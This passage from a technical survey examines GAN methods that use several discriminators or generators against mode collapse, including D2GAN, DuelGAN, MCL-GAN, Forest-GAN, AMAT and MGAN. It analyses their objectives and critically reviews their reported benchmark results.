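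Judging CIFAR-10 samples by eye, Poole and colleagues found that generator losses derived from mode-seeking divergences gave too many green and brown images. Losses derived from forward KL and other mode-covering divergences gave more varied colours and classes, with no visible drop in quality. However, their update holds the density ratio r fixed while the samples move. For forward KL, this gives each sample a loss of r log r, whereas following the true gradient requires −r. The images therefore show that one discriminator can support very different generator losses, but they are poor evidence about forward KL itself.

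One of the NIPS reviewers of *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) asked why a single network for the log ratio would not be enough. In the published version, Nguyen and colleagues report two tests in which the discriminators, D1 and D2, shared parameters. Training failed when the discriminators shared everything except the output layer, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to too few parameters. When the discriminators shared everything except the last two layers, the Inception score on CIFAR-10 was 7.01, compared with 7.15 for separate networks.

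Most of D2GAN's performance therefore did not require two full networks. Neither test used the single-ratio objective above, since each version still had two outputs that could be inconsistent with each other. The same reviewer suggested training with only D1 or only D2 to separate the effects of the new loss and the extra discriminator, but the paper's main text does not include this comparison.

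### What happens when a mode is missing

The combined divergence is infinite for both toy models, because M has an infinite forward KL and J has an infinite reverse KL. In theory, D2GAN therefore rules out both failures equally.

As with the original GAN, however, only the junk enters the generator's loss directly. A sample at x has loss −D1(x) + β log D2(x), and the optimal D2 is infinite on J's junk. The optimal D1 is infinite on B, but M has no samples there. With α = β = 1, each of M's samples on A has a loss of 0.19, which does not reflect the missing half of the data.

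The earlier single-point argument also applies to D2GAN. Another NIPS reviewer warned that the generator could put all its mass on one point if training updated the discriminators too rarely.

The derivation assumes discriminators of unlimited capacity at their optimum, which is hard to achieve when the target is a raw density ratio. Suppose a generator has learned exactly one cluster of the ring of eight Gaussians that Nguyen and colleagues used. At the centre of the next cluster, the optimal D1 is about 3 × 10²⁴ times α. No ordinary network will learn to output such a large number, and a discriminator that falls short gives only a lower bound on the divergence. Nguyen and colleagues recommend lowering α and β for stability, which also shrinks the targets, but not by enough to matter much when the ratio is this large.

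An earlier two-discriminator method deals with the missing samples directly. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) adds an encoder, a network that maps each real image x to a noise vector, from which the generator produces a reconstruction. Training then has two steps:

1. One discriminator compares real images with their reconstructions. The generator learns to fool it and to keep each reconstruction close to the original.
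2. The other discriminator compares reconstructions with ordinary samples. The generator learns to make its ordinary samples resemble the reconstructions.

Every real image is reconstructed, so images from a missing mode contribute to the updates even if the generator never produces such images from random noise.

A separately trained discriminator with noise added to its input estimated how many CelebA test images belonged to missing modes. The count was 17,089 for DCGAN, 3,644 for a version with an encoder and one discriminator, and 74 for the two-step method. The last two methods also differ in their losses, so the extra discriminator may not be the cause of the drop from 3,644 to 74. The counts also depend heavily on how much noise the test adds. For a DCGAN with a smaller noise vector, slightly more noise in the test lowered the count from 5,463 to 590.

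### D2GAN's results

On the ring, a plain GAN produced samples from only one cluster at a time, while D2GAN and Unrolled GAN covered all eight. D2GAN also filled each cluster more evenly. It came closest to the data in both symmetric KL and Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Wasserstein distance is the more independent measure, because D2GAN's objective with equal weights is symmetric KL.

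The results on Stacked MNIST, the test with 1,000 combinations of three digits, look decisive:

| Method | Modes found | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | 628.0 ± 140.9 | 2.58 |
| Unrolled GAN | 817.4 ± 37.9 | 1.43 |
| DCGAN | 849.6 ± 62.7 | 0.73 |
| Reg-GAN | 955.5 ± 18.7 | 0.64 |
| D2GAN | 1,000 | 0.08 |

Even a perfect generator would have a divergence of about 0.02 because of sampling noise, so D2GAN's proportions were nearly right. But Nguyen and colleagues copied the results for all four baselines from other papers, and none is a fair comparison.

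The figures for GAN and Unrolled GAN come from *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), which deliberately used weak networks because models of reasonable size had found all 1,000 modes without unrolling, leaving no room for improvement. The GAN that found 628 modes had a discriminator half the size of its generator. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the count was only 30.6.

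The figures for DCGAN and Reg-GAN, the encoder method with one discriminator, are from a different dataset. In *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*, the three digits are side by side in one larger image, and some digits are more common than others. DCGAN missed between 89 and 205 modes on four versions of this dataset. Subtracting the average number missed from 1,000 gives 849.6 modes covered, and the same calculation for Reg-GAN gives 955.5. The "±" values are the spread across the four versions, not across repeated runs. The original KL figures average 73 for DCGAN and 64 for Reg-GAN, so the figures in D2GAN's table are a hundred times smaller.

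*AdaGAN* (2017) also reports that simple GANs could generate all 1,000 three-digit numbers. It adds that in some runs the classifier labelled images at random, which produced a full count as well.

A single discriminator can match D2GAN's result. *Mode Penalty Generative Adversarial Network with adapted Auto-encoder* (2020) reports 1,000 modes and a divergence of 0.07 for a version of PacGAN whose discriminator judges four samples together. According to *PacGAN*, this discriminator has 4.32 million parameters, 0.3% more than the plain GAN's discriminator in the same test.

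On CIFAR-10, D2GAN had an Inception score of 7.15 ± 0.07, compared with 6.40 for DCGAN. Denoising feature matching, which guides the generator with a denoising autoencoder trained on the discriminator's features, did better, at 7.72 ± 0.13. These two baseline scores are also copied from other papers. D2GAN also beat DCGAN on two larger datasets, STL-10 and ImageNet, where Nguyen and colleagues trained the DCGAN themselves but shrank all the images to 32 × 32 pixels.

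### Other pairs of divergences

Chandana, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs*, replaced D2GAN's logarithmic and linear terms with arbitrary functions ℓ1 and ℓ2:

J = −c1 E_data[ℓ1(D1)] + E_gen[ℓ2(D1)] + E_data[ℓ2(D2)] − c2 E_gen[ℓ1(D2)]

apart from constants. D2GAN is the case ℓ1(t) = −log t and ℓ2(t) = 1 − t, with c1 and c2 in place of α and β. With optimal discriminators, the generator minimises c1 times an f-divergence from p to q plus c2 times an f-divergence from q to p. For a weight c, the function f is

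f_c(u) = max over t of ( ℓ2(t)/c − u ℓ1(t) )

This is convex because it is a maximum of straight lines in u.

They study one family of functions in detail, ℓ_a(t) = (a/(a − 1)) · (1 − t^((a−1)/a)), with a = a1 for ℓ1 and a larger value, a2, for ℓ2. D2GAN is the limit as a1 approaches 1 and a2 goes to infinity. The optimal discriminators are (c1 p/q)^k and (c2 q/p)^k, with k = a1·a2/(a2 − a1). Both are functions of the ratio p/q, so one estimate of that ratio could again supply both discriminators.

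Chandana and colleagues argue that using two settings requires two discriminators. But if a single ordinary discriminator used different settings for real and generated data, its optimal score when the generator matches the data would still be constant across samples, although the constant would not be ½. They require only that the scores of D1 and D2 be constant in this case. The single-discriminator game would also still reduce to an f-divergence with its minimum at q = p.

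Unlike D2GAN, the family can give a finite combined divergence for both toy models. It does so when a1 is below 1 and a2 is above 1. For example, at a1 = ½ and a2 = 2 with equal weights of 1, M and J each score 1.73 above a perfect model. But the reported experiment uses a1 = 0.6 and a2 = 0.9, where the divergence is infinite for both.

That experiment uses the ring of eight Gaussians and no images. D2GAN and the new method both covered every cluster and brought the Wasserstein distance close to zero. Chandana and colleagues conclude that their method converges faster and more stably. However, they trained it with a learning rate of 0.001 and D2GAN with 0.0002, and this fivefold difference alone could explain the faster convergence. They also chose its settings after a search and report only one random seed for it. The theorems are a real generalisation, but the evidence for faster training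 is weak.

### DuelGAN

Two discriminators with the same task tend to become alike as they improve. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *DuelGAN*, tried to prevent this by making each discriminator's objective depend on the other's verdicts. Both start from the usual GAN objective. Each then receives an additional term, with overall weight w, that has two parts:

- a reward for matching the other discriminator's verdict, real or generated, on the same sample
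- a penalty, with weight d, for matching its verdict on a different, randomly chosen sample

Wei and colleagues describe the penalty as a punishment for agreeing too much, which should keep the discriminators diverse and so prevent collapse. Their formula for the optimal discriminator implies something different. Let s be the usual optimal score, p/(p + q), let v be 1 if the other discriminator calls the sample real and 0 if not, and let h be the share of all samples that it calls real. Then

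optimal score = (2s + w(v − d·h)) / (2 + w(1 − d))

When w = 0.5 and d = 0.3, the highest values used in training, and h = ½, a sample that would normally score 0.6 scores 0.69 if the other discriminator labels it real. A sample that would normally score 0.4 scores 0.31 if the other discriminator labels it generated. The extra term moves each discriminator towards the other's label for that sample, and a larger d moves it further. The penalty removes only the reward for agreement that comes from giving most samples the same label. Consistent with this, Wei and colleagues observed that agreement between the discriminators rose during training.

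Each proof covers only a special case of the method. The proof that the best generator matches the data assumes d = 0, the proof that a bad discriminator does not disrupt its partner assumes d = 1, and the convergence proof assumes w = 0, which removes the extra term. In practice, w and d start at 0, rise, and return to about 0 by the end.

The results are better than the theory. Wei and colleagues trained three methods with broadly the same network design and recorded the best FID of each:

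| Dataset | DCGAN | D2GAN | DuelGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.86 | 22.20 | 7.87 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.78 | 29.33 | 21.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.45 | 27.38 | 21.55 |
| STL-10 | 59.79 | 54.12 | 51.37 |
| CelebA | 17.38 | 17.30 | 13.95 |
| VGGFace2 | 49.99 | 20.67 | 19.05 |

This is also the best available comparison of D2GAN with a single discriminator. D2GAN was far better on VGGFace2, a set of face photographs, and somewhat better on STL-10. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 or CelebA and did worse on the two simplest datasets. Its advantage over DCGAN on CIFAR-10 appeared in Inception score but not in FID.

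DuelGAN had the lowest FID of the three on every dataset, but its results depend heavily on tuning. Of 15 combinations of w and d on STL-10, only two beat D2GAN, and two did worse than DCGAN. None of the 15 set w to 0, which would have removed the duel and left two ordinary discriminators, so the gain over DCGAN could come from the second discriminator alone. FID also doesn't show whether coverage or quality improved.

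Wei and colleagues also added the duel to StyleGAN-ADA, a version of StyleGAN designed for limited data. On FFHQ faces, FID fell from 7.24 to 6.01. On CelebA at a higher resolution, it fell from 4.85 to either 4.32 or 4.52, since the main text and the appendix give different figures.

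## Discriminators that specialise in parts of the data

The methods in the previous two sections train every discriminator on samples from the whole dataset. Other methods make each discriminator responsible for only part of it, so that each can draw the generator towards a different part. MCL-GAN is the best documented of these, and its evaluation includes a test of how much the specialisation itself contributes.

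### Dividing the data without labels

Most image datasets have no labels for assigning images to discriminators, so the model has to learn the partition during training. *Domain Partitioning Network* uses a classifier for this. The generator receives one of N codes along with its noise, and the classifier learns to predict the code from the generated sample. The classifier's prediction then determines which of N discriminators handles each sample, real or generated.

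Specialised discriminators work best when their number matches the number of modes. On one-dimensional data with five clusters, the KL divergence from the data fell from 0.81 with two discriminators to 0.25 with five, then rose to 0.56 with eight. These figures use the best results from 20 runs. All codes are equally common, so a cluster with two codes gets too many samples. GMAN, whose discriminators all have the same task, had a divergence between 1.36 and 1.74 on the same data.

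*MCL-GAN* (Choi and Han, 2021) drops the classifier and uses the discriminators' own scores to divide the data. It adapts multiple choice learning, which trains several models but updates only the one that does best on each training example. The discriminators share every layer except the last, so each extra one adds few parameters.

### One batch of MCL-GAN training

Suppose there are two discriminators, and a batch contains two real samples on A, two real samples on B, and four generated samples, all on A. The table gives each discriminator's current score and the target that training moves it towards:

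| Samples | D1 score | D2 score | D1 target | D2 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, on A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | ½ |
| Real, on B | 0.3 | 0.6 | ½ | 1 |
| Generated, on A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

1. Each real sample goes to the discriminator that gives it the highest score, which becomes its expert. D1 gets the samples on A and D2 gets those on B. Each expert learns to score its own samples closer to 1.
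2. The other discriminator gets a neutral target of ½ for the same sample. This discourages confident scores on data outside its own part. The neutral targets carry a weight α, and 0.01 worked best on MNIST.
3. Both discriminators learn to reject all four generated samples.
4. A balance loss checks that the real samples are spread evenly. A softmax turns the scores on A into shares of 57% for D1 and 43% for D2, and the shares on B are the reverse. They average 50% each, so the loss is zero. If D1 had the higher score everywhere, the loss would push D2's scores up relative to D1's.
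5. The generator updates last. Each generated sample takes its main loss from the discriminator that scores it highest, which here is D1. An optional second balance loss rewards the generator for spreading its samples over the discriminators in the same proportions as the real data.

Choi and Han reduce the weight of the first balance loss during training because the natural clusters in a dataset may differ in size. They also offer an l1 penalty, meant to switch off surplus discriminators by pushing many values to zero. In the appendix's results for 20 discriminators and a ring of eight clusters, 16 discriminators stayed active without the penalty and eight with it. The main text swaps these two numbers, but the appendix's version fits the purpose of the penalty. On MNIST, the penalty left about ten of 40 discriminators active.

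### What the experts add in theory

If the networks had unlimited capacity, the experts would add nothing. The expert for a point x trains on all the real and generated samples there, so its optimal score is p/(p + q), where p and q are the densities of real and generated data at x. The other discriminators' optimal scores at x are lower. The generator's main loss uses the highest score, so it would be the same as the loss from a single optimal discriminator.

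In the example, D1 would end up giving A a score of ⅓, and D2 would end up giving B a score of 1. A single discriminator trained against model M, which puts all its probability on A, would give the same scores. Any benefit from specialising must therefore come from the limits of real networks, perhaps because each final layer has an easier task.

The earlier single-point argument also applies to the generator's main loss, because each sample's loss depends only on its own highest score. Only the second balance loss depends on how the samples are distributed, so only it can make a mixture the best response. Choi and Han got fairly good results without this loss, and adding it in a test on MNIST with ten discriminators raised recall from 0.971 to 0.981. Most of MCL-GAN's variety must therefore come from the course of training, as it did for the ensembles that evaluate every sample.

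### MCL-GAN's results

Choi and Han measured recall and precision with the F8 and F1/8 scores from the precision-recall curve. The table gives recall and then precision for a DCGAN trained with the original GAN loss. The last three rows change the rule that assigns real samples to experts:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discriminator | 0.896 / 0.778 | 0.936 / 0.900 | 0.834 / 0.839 |
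| GMAN, five discriminators | 0.968 / 0.976 | 0.909 / 0.955 | 0.888 / 0.873 |
| MCL-GAN, five discriminators | 0.985 / 0.977 | 0.977 / 0.929 | 0.955 / 0.957 |
| Five, random assignment | 0.971 / 0.954 | 0.930 / 0.917 | 0.930 / 0.946 |
| Five, lowest score becomes expert | 0.913 / 0.904 | 0.943 / 0.906 | 0.945 / 0.893 |
| Ten, assignment by true class | 0.978 / 0.966 | 0.969 / 0.935 | – |

MCL-GAN improved both precision and recall over a single discriminator on all three datasets, which truncation could not have done if it only traded one for the other. On Fashion-MNIST, MCL-GAN's recall was 0.068 higher than GMAN's but its precision was 0.026 lower, so neither was better overall. GMAN's recall on that dataset was also lower than a single discriminator's.

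The single-discriminator baseline on MNIST is weak. When Choi and Han replaced the original loss with a squared-error loss (LSGAN), one discriminator reached a recall of 0.977 and a precision of 0.957. Ten MCL-GAN discriminators with the same loss reached a recall of 0.983 and a precision of 0.980. Changing the loss was therefore enough to get most of the apparent gain on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, the squared-error loss did not improve the single-discriminator baseline, and MCL-GAN kept its advantage in recall.

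On CIFAR-10, these were the FIDs for a DCGAN generator, with ten discriminators for each ensemble:

| Method | FID |
|---|---|
| One discriminator | 37.70 |
| GMAN | 37.11 |
| Hypervolume method of Albuquerque and colleagues | 30.26 |
| MCL-GAN | 26.87 |

Choi and Han took the single-discriminator figure from other work, so the drop of about 11 points may partly reflect differences in set-up. In another comparison, with a different DCGAN, MCL-GAN with five discriminators scored 17.15, and a method that repeatedly clusters the data and gives the cluster labels to the GAN scored 18.70.

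FID does not show whether the CIFAR-10 gain came from coverage. Choi and Han also ran a classifier on the generated images and measured the KL divergence between the label frequencies and a uniform distribution. It was 0.053 for one discriminator and 0.047 for MCL-GAN, a small improvement. Variety within each class, measured by a perceptual distance between images, was the same for both.

With the stronger StyleGAN2 generator, MCL-GAN lowered FID on CIFAR-10 from 9.06 to 7.13. Recall rose only from 0.979 to 0.985 and precision from 0.984 to 0.989, since both were already near their maximum. On 30,000 CelebA faces, recall rose from 0.730 to 0.988, while FID fell only from 9.37 to 8.41. Choi and Han mark that comparison as copied from earlier work, and a difference in measurement seems likely to explain part of the rise in recall.

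None of these tables includes results from repeated runs. But Choi and Han did report the spread between runs for an MNIST stability test and for two conditional tasks, image translation and text-to-image generation. The largest gain was in dog-to-cat translation, where three discriminators cut FID from 62.85 ± 0.21 to 20.61 ± 0.05. In winter-to-summer translation, FID rose slightly, from 47.37 ± 3.25 to 49.41 ± 1.29.

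### How much comes from specialisation

Random assignment gives each discriminator examples from all parts of the data, so none can specialise. On MNIST, it still achieved 84% of MCL-GAN's gain in recall over a single discriminator and 88% of its gain in precision. On CelebA, it achieved 79% of the gain in recall and 91% of the gain in precision. Choosing experts by score instead added 0.014 to recall and 0.023 to precision on MNIST, and 0.025 to recall and 0.011 to precision on CelebA.

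Those differences are small compared with how much single runs vary. In the stability test, four runs of the same MNIST set-up had a standard deviation of about 0.005 in recall and up to 0.009 in precision. Three tables also give different recalls, 0.985, 0.983 and 0.979, for what appears to be the same five-discriminator model.

The best evidence for specialisation comes from Fashion-MNIST, where recall was 0.977 with MCL-GAN, 0.930 with random assignment and 0.936 with a single discriminator. The single discriminator's recall differed by only 0.008 between two tables, so noise is unlikely to explain the 0.047 gap between MCL-GAN and random assignment.

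Finding the right parts of the data seems to matter less. On MNIST, assigning each class to its own discriminator did no better than letting ten discriminators divide the data themselves. MCL-GAN with a hinge loss covered all eight clusters of a ring with only two discriminators. The discriminators still learn meaningful parts. On CelebA, images of people with lipstick and people with heavy make-up were split among the discriminators in nearly identical proportions, while images of people with blond hair and people with black hair were split in quite different proportions.

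Results on CIFAR-10 provide some evidence against strict specialisation. With ten discriminators and one expert per image, recall was 0.902 and precision was 0.937. With five experts per image, so that each discriminator learned from much more of the data, recall rose to 0.917 and precision to 0.948. On MNIST, however, seven experts per image gave clearly worse results than one.

The balance loss matters more than the exact number of experts. Without either balance loss, training with ten discriminators on MNIST gave a recall of 0.926 and a precision of 0.856, because a few discriminators took nearly all the data. Adding only the discriminators' balance loss raised recall to 0.973 and precision to 0.966. The neutral targets mainly affected quality, since removing them lowered precision from 0.977 to 0.951 and left recall almost unchanged.

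Adding discriminators beyond five did not help. Recall on MNIST stayed between 0.972 and 0.979 from five discriminators to 40. The l1 penalty reduced the number of discriminators in use without improving either score, so its main benefit is that the user does not have to guess the right number.

Even with random assignment, the MCL-GAN in the ablation differs from an ordinary GAN in both its number of discriminators and its use of neutral targets. Choi and Han did not test a single discriminator with neutral targets on part of the real data, so some of the gain from random assignment could come from the softer training signal from the neutral targets.

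### Different parts of each batch

In microbatchGAN, which Mordido and colleagues introduced in 2020, the parts change with every batch. Each of K discriminators receives its own share of the generated samples, called a microbatch, and learns to distinguish it from everything else. Discriminator k has the objective

V_k = E_real[log D_k(x)] + E_own[log(1 − D_k(G(z)))] + α E_other[log D_k(G(z))]

where "own" means its microbatch, "other" means the rest of the generated batch, and α sets the weight on diversity. The discriminators raise these objectives and the generator lowers their sum. At α = 0, each discriminator has the ordinary GAN task.

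If D_k can distinguish its own microbatch from the others, the generator can lower its loss by getting high scores on that microbatch and low scores on the others, which requires samples that differ. Mordido and colleagues conclude that a generator can't fully minimise its loss by producing only one image, even if the discriminators stay fixed.

The proof overlooks that the generator does not know which microbatch a noise vector will join. Any vector is equally likely to join any of them, so the expected loss for a sample at x is proportional to

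Σ_k [ log(1 − D_k(x)) + α log D_k(x) ]

This depends only on x, so some single point still minimises it. Any protection against collapse must come from training, where each discriminator has just learned from the same batch the generator is about to use.

The formula also explains why a large α leads to poor samples. With α = 0.1, a score of 0.9 from one discriminator contributes −2.31 to the generator's loss and a score of 0.01 contributes −0.47, so the more realistic sample gives the lower loss. With α = 0.6, the contributions are −2.37 and −2.77, so the loss is lower for the sample that the discriminator scores as almost certainly fake.

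In experiments on a ring of eight clusters, the generator eventually covered every cluster when α was between 0.1 and 0.5, although its early samples were varied but unrealistic. When α was 0.6 or more, it never produced realistic samples. Mordido and colleagues therefore let the generator raise α gradually, through a function that keeps it below 1. When they removed that limit, the generator kept raising α and its images lost realism.

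The table gives the lowest FID during training for the version that limits α with a sigmoid:

| Discriminators | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary GAN) | 22.7 | 84.8 | 38.5 |
| 2 | 23.5 | 90.8 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 81.4 | 40.4 |
| 10 | 18.0 | 79.0 | 34.8 |

On every dataset, two discriminators did worse than one and ten did better. In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison with larger networks, however, two microbatch discriminators beat one, with FIDs between 65.5 and 66.9. Two discriminators with dropout and no microbatch task did about as well. For images, the only separate measure of variety was intra FID, which does not use the real data, so these experiments do not show that coverage improved.

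### Random parts of the training set

*PAR-GAN* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) divides the training set once, at random, into parts that do not overlap, and trains a different discriminator on each part. The design is meant to protect privacy against membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Since each real image trains only one discriminator, a generator that copies an image will probably get a high score from that discriminator but not necessarily from the others.

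PAR-GAN splits the training data at random, so its discriminators do not get their own modes when the parts are large enough for each to contain every mode. But the parts shrink as the number of discriminators grows. In *Membership Privacy-preserving GAN*, Ha, Hwang and colleagues (2022) tested PAR-GAN with only 220 training images and found that attacks using the discriminators' scores grew more accurate as training continued. They attribute this to overfitting, which is easier when each discriminator has only a fraction of the images. They were comparing PAR-GAN with their own method, in a setting they chose to favour the attacker. *MGMD-GAN* (Arefin, 2024) also gives discriminators disjoint parts of the data, and it uses several generators as well.

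Forest-GAN avoids dividing the data into ever smaller parts. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Discriminative Forests Improve Generative Diversity for Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2024) based it on random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each discriminator gets a bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the training set and drawn from it at random with replacement. Such a sample contains about 63% of the distinct images, some more than once. The generator learns from the average of the discriminators' feedback.

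On STL-10, a set of photographs, this generally improved both coverage and quality. The table compares one and ten discriminators with the same total number of parameters:

| Total parameters | Discriminators | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 30.71 | 0.538 | 0.471 |
| 1 million | 10 | 24.52 | 0.556 | 0.554 |
| 10 million | 1 | 31.23 | 0.515 | 0.501 |
| 10 million | 10 | 19.27 | 0.607 | 0.596 |

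The best results in this section for gains in coverage and quality together come from this method, which has no specialists. However, Chen, Li and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, and they measured precision and recall with a modified nearest-neighbour method that has a setting tuned on artificial data. They also did not train ten discriminators on the full dataset for comparison, so the gains may not come from the bootstrap samples.

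The comparison with PAR-GAN is more informative about how to divide the data. With 50,000 STL-10 images, increasing the number of discriminators from two to five made PAR-GAN worse and Forest-GAN slightly better. With 100,000 images, PAR-GAN collapsed with two discriminators and recovered with five, so its problems cannot come only from giving each discriminator less data.

PAR-GAN and Forest-GAN performed nearly equally on 200,000 photographs of cats. StyleGAN2-ADA had a precision of 0.595 and a recall of 0.202. Five PAR-GAN discriminators raised these to 0.624 and 0.274, and five Forest-GAN discriminators raised them to 0.625 and 0.279. FID fell from 9.22 to 7.45 with PAR-GAN and to 6.87 with Forest-GAN. With enough data, overlap between the discriminators' parts of the data made little difference to coverage.

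Forest-GAN can need many discriminators. On nine artificial clusters, one discriminator led the generator to four of them, and the generator did not cover all nine until there were 20 discriminators. Its theory is also less useful than it looks. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that the ensemble's error in telling real from generated samples is at most

r(1 − s²)/s²

where s is the discriminators' average strength and r is the average correlation between them. Strength is zero when they do no better than chance, which is exactly what happens when the generator matches the data. The bound then becomes infinite, so it says least about the ensemble when the generator is at its best.

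### Adding a discriminator when one forgets

When a generator cycles between modes, the discriminator may lose what it learned about the modes the generator has left. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier ability while learning something new. In *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training*, Mangalam and Garg (2021) start with one discriminator and add another when they detect forgetting.

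They first looked for forgetting on Stacked MNIST. At intervals during training, they trained a small classifier to identify the mode of real images from the discriminator's internal features. With one discriminator, the classifier's accuracy fell almost to its level with a randomly initialised discriminator, and the number of modes the generator covered also collapsed. With their method, both stayed high. However, forgetting may be partly a result of mode collapse as well as a cause.

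The method, AMAT, keeps a few real images as reminders, at most one per mode. It adds a discriminator if, on any reminder,

highest score > a × average score

where a starts at 1.5 and grows with each addition. An unusually high score is supposed to indicate that the generator produces few good samples near that image. With only one discriminator, though, the highest score equals the average, so the printed rule can't add a second one unless the score is negative. That is the reverse of the stated intention, so the published description of the first addition seems to be incomplete or wrong.

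Real samples go to randomly chosen discriminators. A generated sample usually goes to the discriminator that gives it the lowest score, so a discriminator that already rejects samples from one mode keeps training on them. The generator's loss also gives the most weight to the lowest-scoring discriminator, whereas MCL-GAN uses the highest-scoring one.

On Stacked MNIST, AMAT covered all 1,000 modes with a KL divergence of 0.078. Mangalam and Garg compared this with the same copied baselines that D2GAN's paper used, so their comparison is no fairer than that paper's. On artificial data of increasing complexity, AMAT covered the modes up to the fourth of five levels and failed at the fifth, as did Unrolled GAN and D2GAN.

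On CIFAR-10, AMAT lowered the FID of all five GANs in the test. Mangalam and Garg also widened the single discriminators to roughly match AMAT's final number of parameters:

| GAN | Usual discriminator | Parameter-matched discriminator | AMAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 33.42 | 34.7 | 30.14 |
| ResNet GAN | 28.91 | 36.4 | 16.35 |
| WGAN-GP | 19.2 | 19.1 | 17.2 |
| SN-GAN | 14.21 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
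| BigGAN | 8.94 | 10.5 | 6.11 |

Widening did not reproduce the gains. The improvement ranged from very large for the ResNet GAN to slight for SN-GAN, which already normalises its discriminator's weights. Without precision or recall figures, it is unclear how much of the improvement was in coverage. With BigGAN, FID fell for each of the ten classes, most for frogs (from 17.95 to 11.50).

AMAT is also sensitive to how it is set up. Mangalam and Garg tried five changes to the BigGAN version, and four of them gave a higher FID than BigGAN without AMAT. Letting the method add more than seven discriminators raised FID to 14.23, and sending generated samples to random discriminators raised it to 12.5. The best results came with three or fewer added discriminators. Choosing the reminders also requires some knowledge of the modes. For CIFAR-10, Mangalam and Garg used one image from each labelled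 class, so the trigger relied on labels that MCL-GAN does not need.

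## Mixtures of generators

The methods in the last three sections give one generator feedback from several discriminators. A mixture uses several generators instead, and picks one of them at random each time it produces a sample. If generator k has density p_k and the mixture picks it with probability π_k, the mixture's density is

p_mix(x) = Σ_k π_k p_k(x)

The random choice helps with separate modes. A single continuous generator that covers two of them has to map some noise vectors to points between them, a limit that a later section examines. In a mixture, one generator can cover A and another can cover B, so neither has to produce points in between. Each generator is then as incomplete as model M, but with equal weights the mixture matches the data exactly.

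A mixture of generators covers every part of the data that any member covers, so its highest recall is at least that of its best member. Its highest precision is only the weighted average of its members' precisions, because the mixture includes every member's bad samples. For example, mixing M and J in equal parts gives full coverage but a quality of only ¾. A good mixture therefore needs members that each produce few bad samples and cover different parts of the data, but nothing in the ordinary GAN objective makes them differ.

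### Rewarding generators for being identifiable

MGAN, which Hoang and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a classifier to the usual networks. The discriminator compares real samples with samples from the whole mixture. The classifier receives only generated samples and estimates the probability C_k(x) that generator k made each one. The objective is

E_data[log D(x)] + E_mix[log(1 − D(x))] − β Σ_k π_k E_k[log C_k(x)]

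where E_k is an average over generator k's samples and β sets the weight on diversity. The discriminator raises this objective, while the generators and the classifier lower it. The generators and the classifier are on the same side, since both gain when it is easy to tell who made a sample.

For fixed generators, the optimal classifier gives the share of the mixture's density at x that comes from each generator:

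optimal C_k(x) = π_k p_k(x) / p_mix(x)

The average of log C_k over generator k's samples is then KL(p_k || p_mix) + log π_k. Adding up these KL divergences with weights π_k gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence among the generators, which extends the two-distribution version to K distributions. With an optimal discriminator as well, the generators minimise, apart from constants,

2 · JSD(data, mixture) − β · JSD(among generators)

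The second divergence is zero when all the generators are identical. It is largest when no two of them overlap, and with equal weights its maximum is log K.

The table applies this to two equally weighted generators and data split evenly between A and B:

| Generator 1 | Generator 2 | 2 · JSD(data, mixture) | JSD among generators | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.431 | 0 | 0.431 |
| A and B | A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
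| A | B | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693β |
| A | Junk | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 − 0.693β |

Without the diversity term, the loss is the same whether the generators divide the modes or each cover both. Any positive β favours dividing them. But the last row shows that if β is above about 0.38, a generator that produces junk has a lower loss than one that duplicates the other generator's samples from A. Moving to B would lower the loss further, but there is a risk that a generator that has not found B could lower its loss by leaving the data altogether.

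Hoang and colleagues also proved that if the data consist of K components that do not overlap, with the same weights π_k as the mixture, the objective is minimized when each generator matches a different component. The mixture then equals the data distribution, so the first divergence is zero, and the generators do not overlap, so the second is as large as it can be.

The theorem assumes that the number of generators and their weights fit the data. MGAN fixes its weights in advance, and in practice makes them equal, so the K components have to be equally common. This leaves some flexibility because a component does not have to be a single mode. For example, four generators could each cover two of eight clusters. But this also means that the theorem does not guarantee each generator its own mode. The loss would be the same if every generator covered a slice of every digit, as long as the slices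 did not overlap.

### How strong the reward should be

Hoang and colleagues varied β on a ring of eight Gaussian clusters, using four generators. At β = 0, all the samples gathered around one cluster. At 0.25, they gathered near four clusters, and at 0.5 the generators covered all eight. At 0.75 and 1.0, the samples again formed four clusters, which became tighter as β rose.

The theory does not predict this pattern. Four generators with two clusters each would minimise the objective for every positive β, so the differences must come from imperfect networks and the course of training.

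The single-point argument partly explains this. In training, generator k lowers the average of −log D(x) − β log C_k(x) over its own samples. Against a fixed discriminator and classifier, that average is lowest when all of the samples are at one point. K generators therefore need at most K distinct outputs, much as N fixed discriminators could require at most N. The diversity term does not prevent this, because it rewards only differences between generators, and K separate points already maximize it. A tight, isolated cluster is probably also easiest for an imperfect classifier to identify, which would explain why a high β made the clusters shrink.

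The number of generators had a more predictable effect. Mixtures of two, three, four and ten generators all covered the eight clusters, and larger mixtures left fewer stray points between neighbouring clusters. This fits the bridging argument. A continuous generator that covers n clusters needs at least n − 1 bridges, so K generators that divide eight clusters among themselves need at least 8 − K.

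With ten generators, two shared one cluster and a third produced samples around a cluster that was already covered. If the first two produced samples only in their shared cluster, that cluster got 20% of the samples when it should have had 12.5%.

### MGAN on photographs

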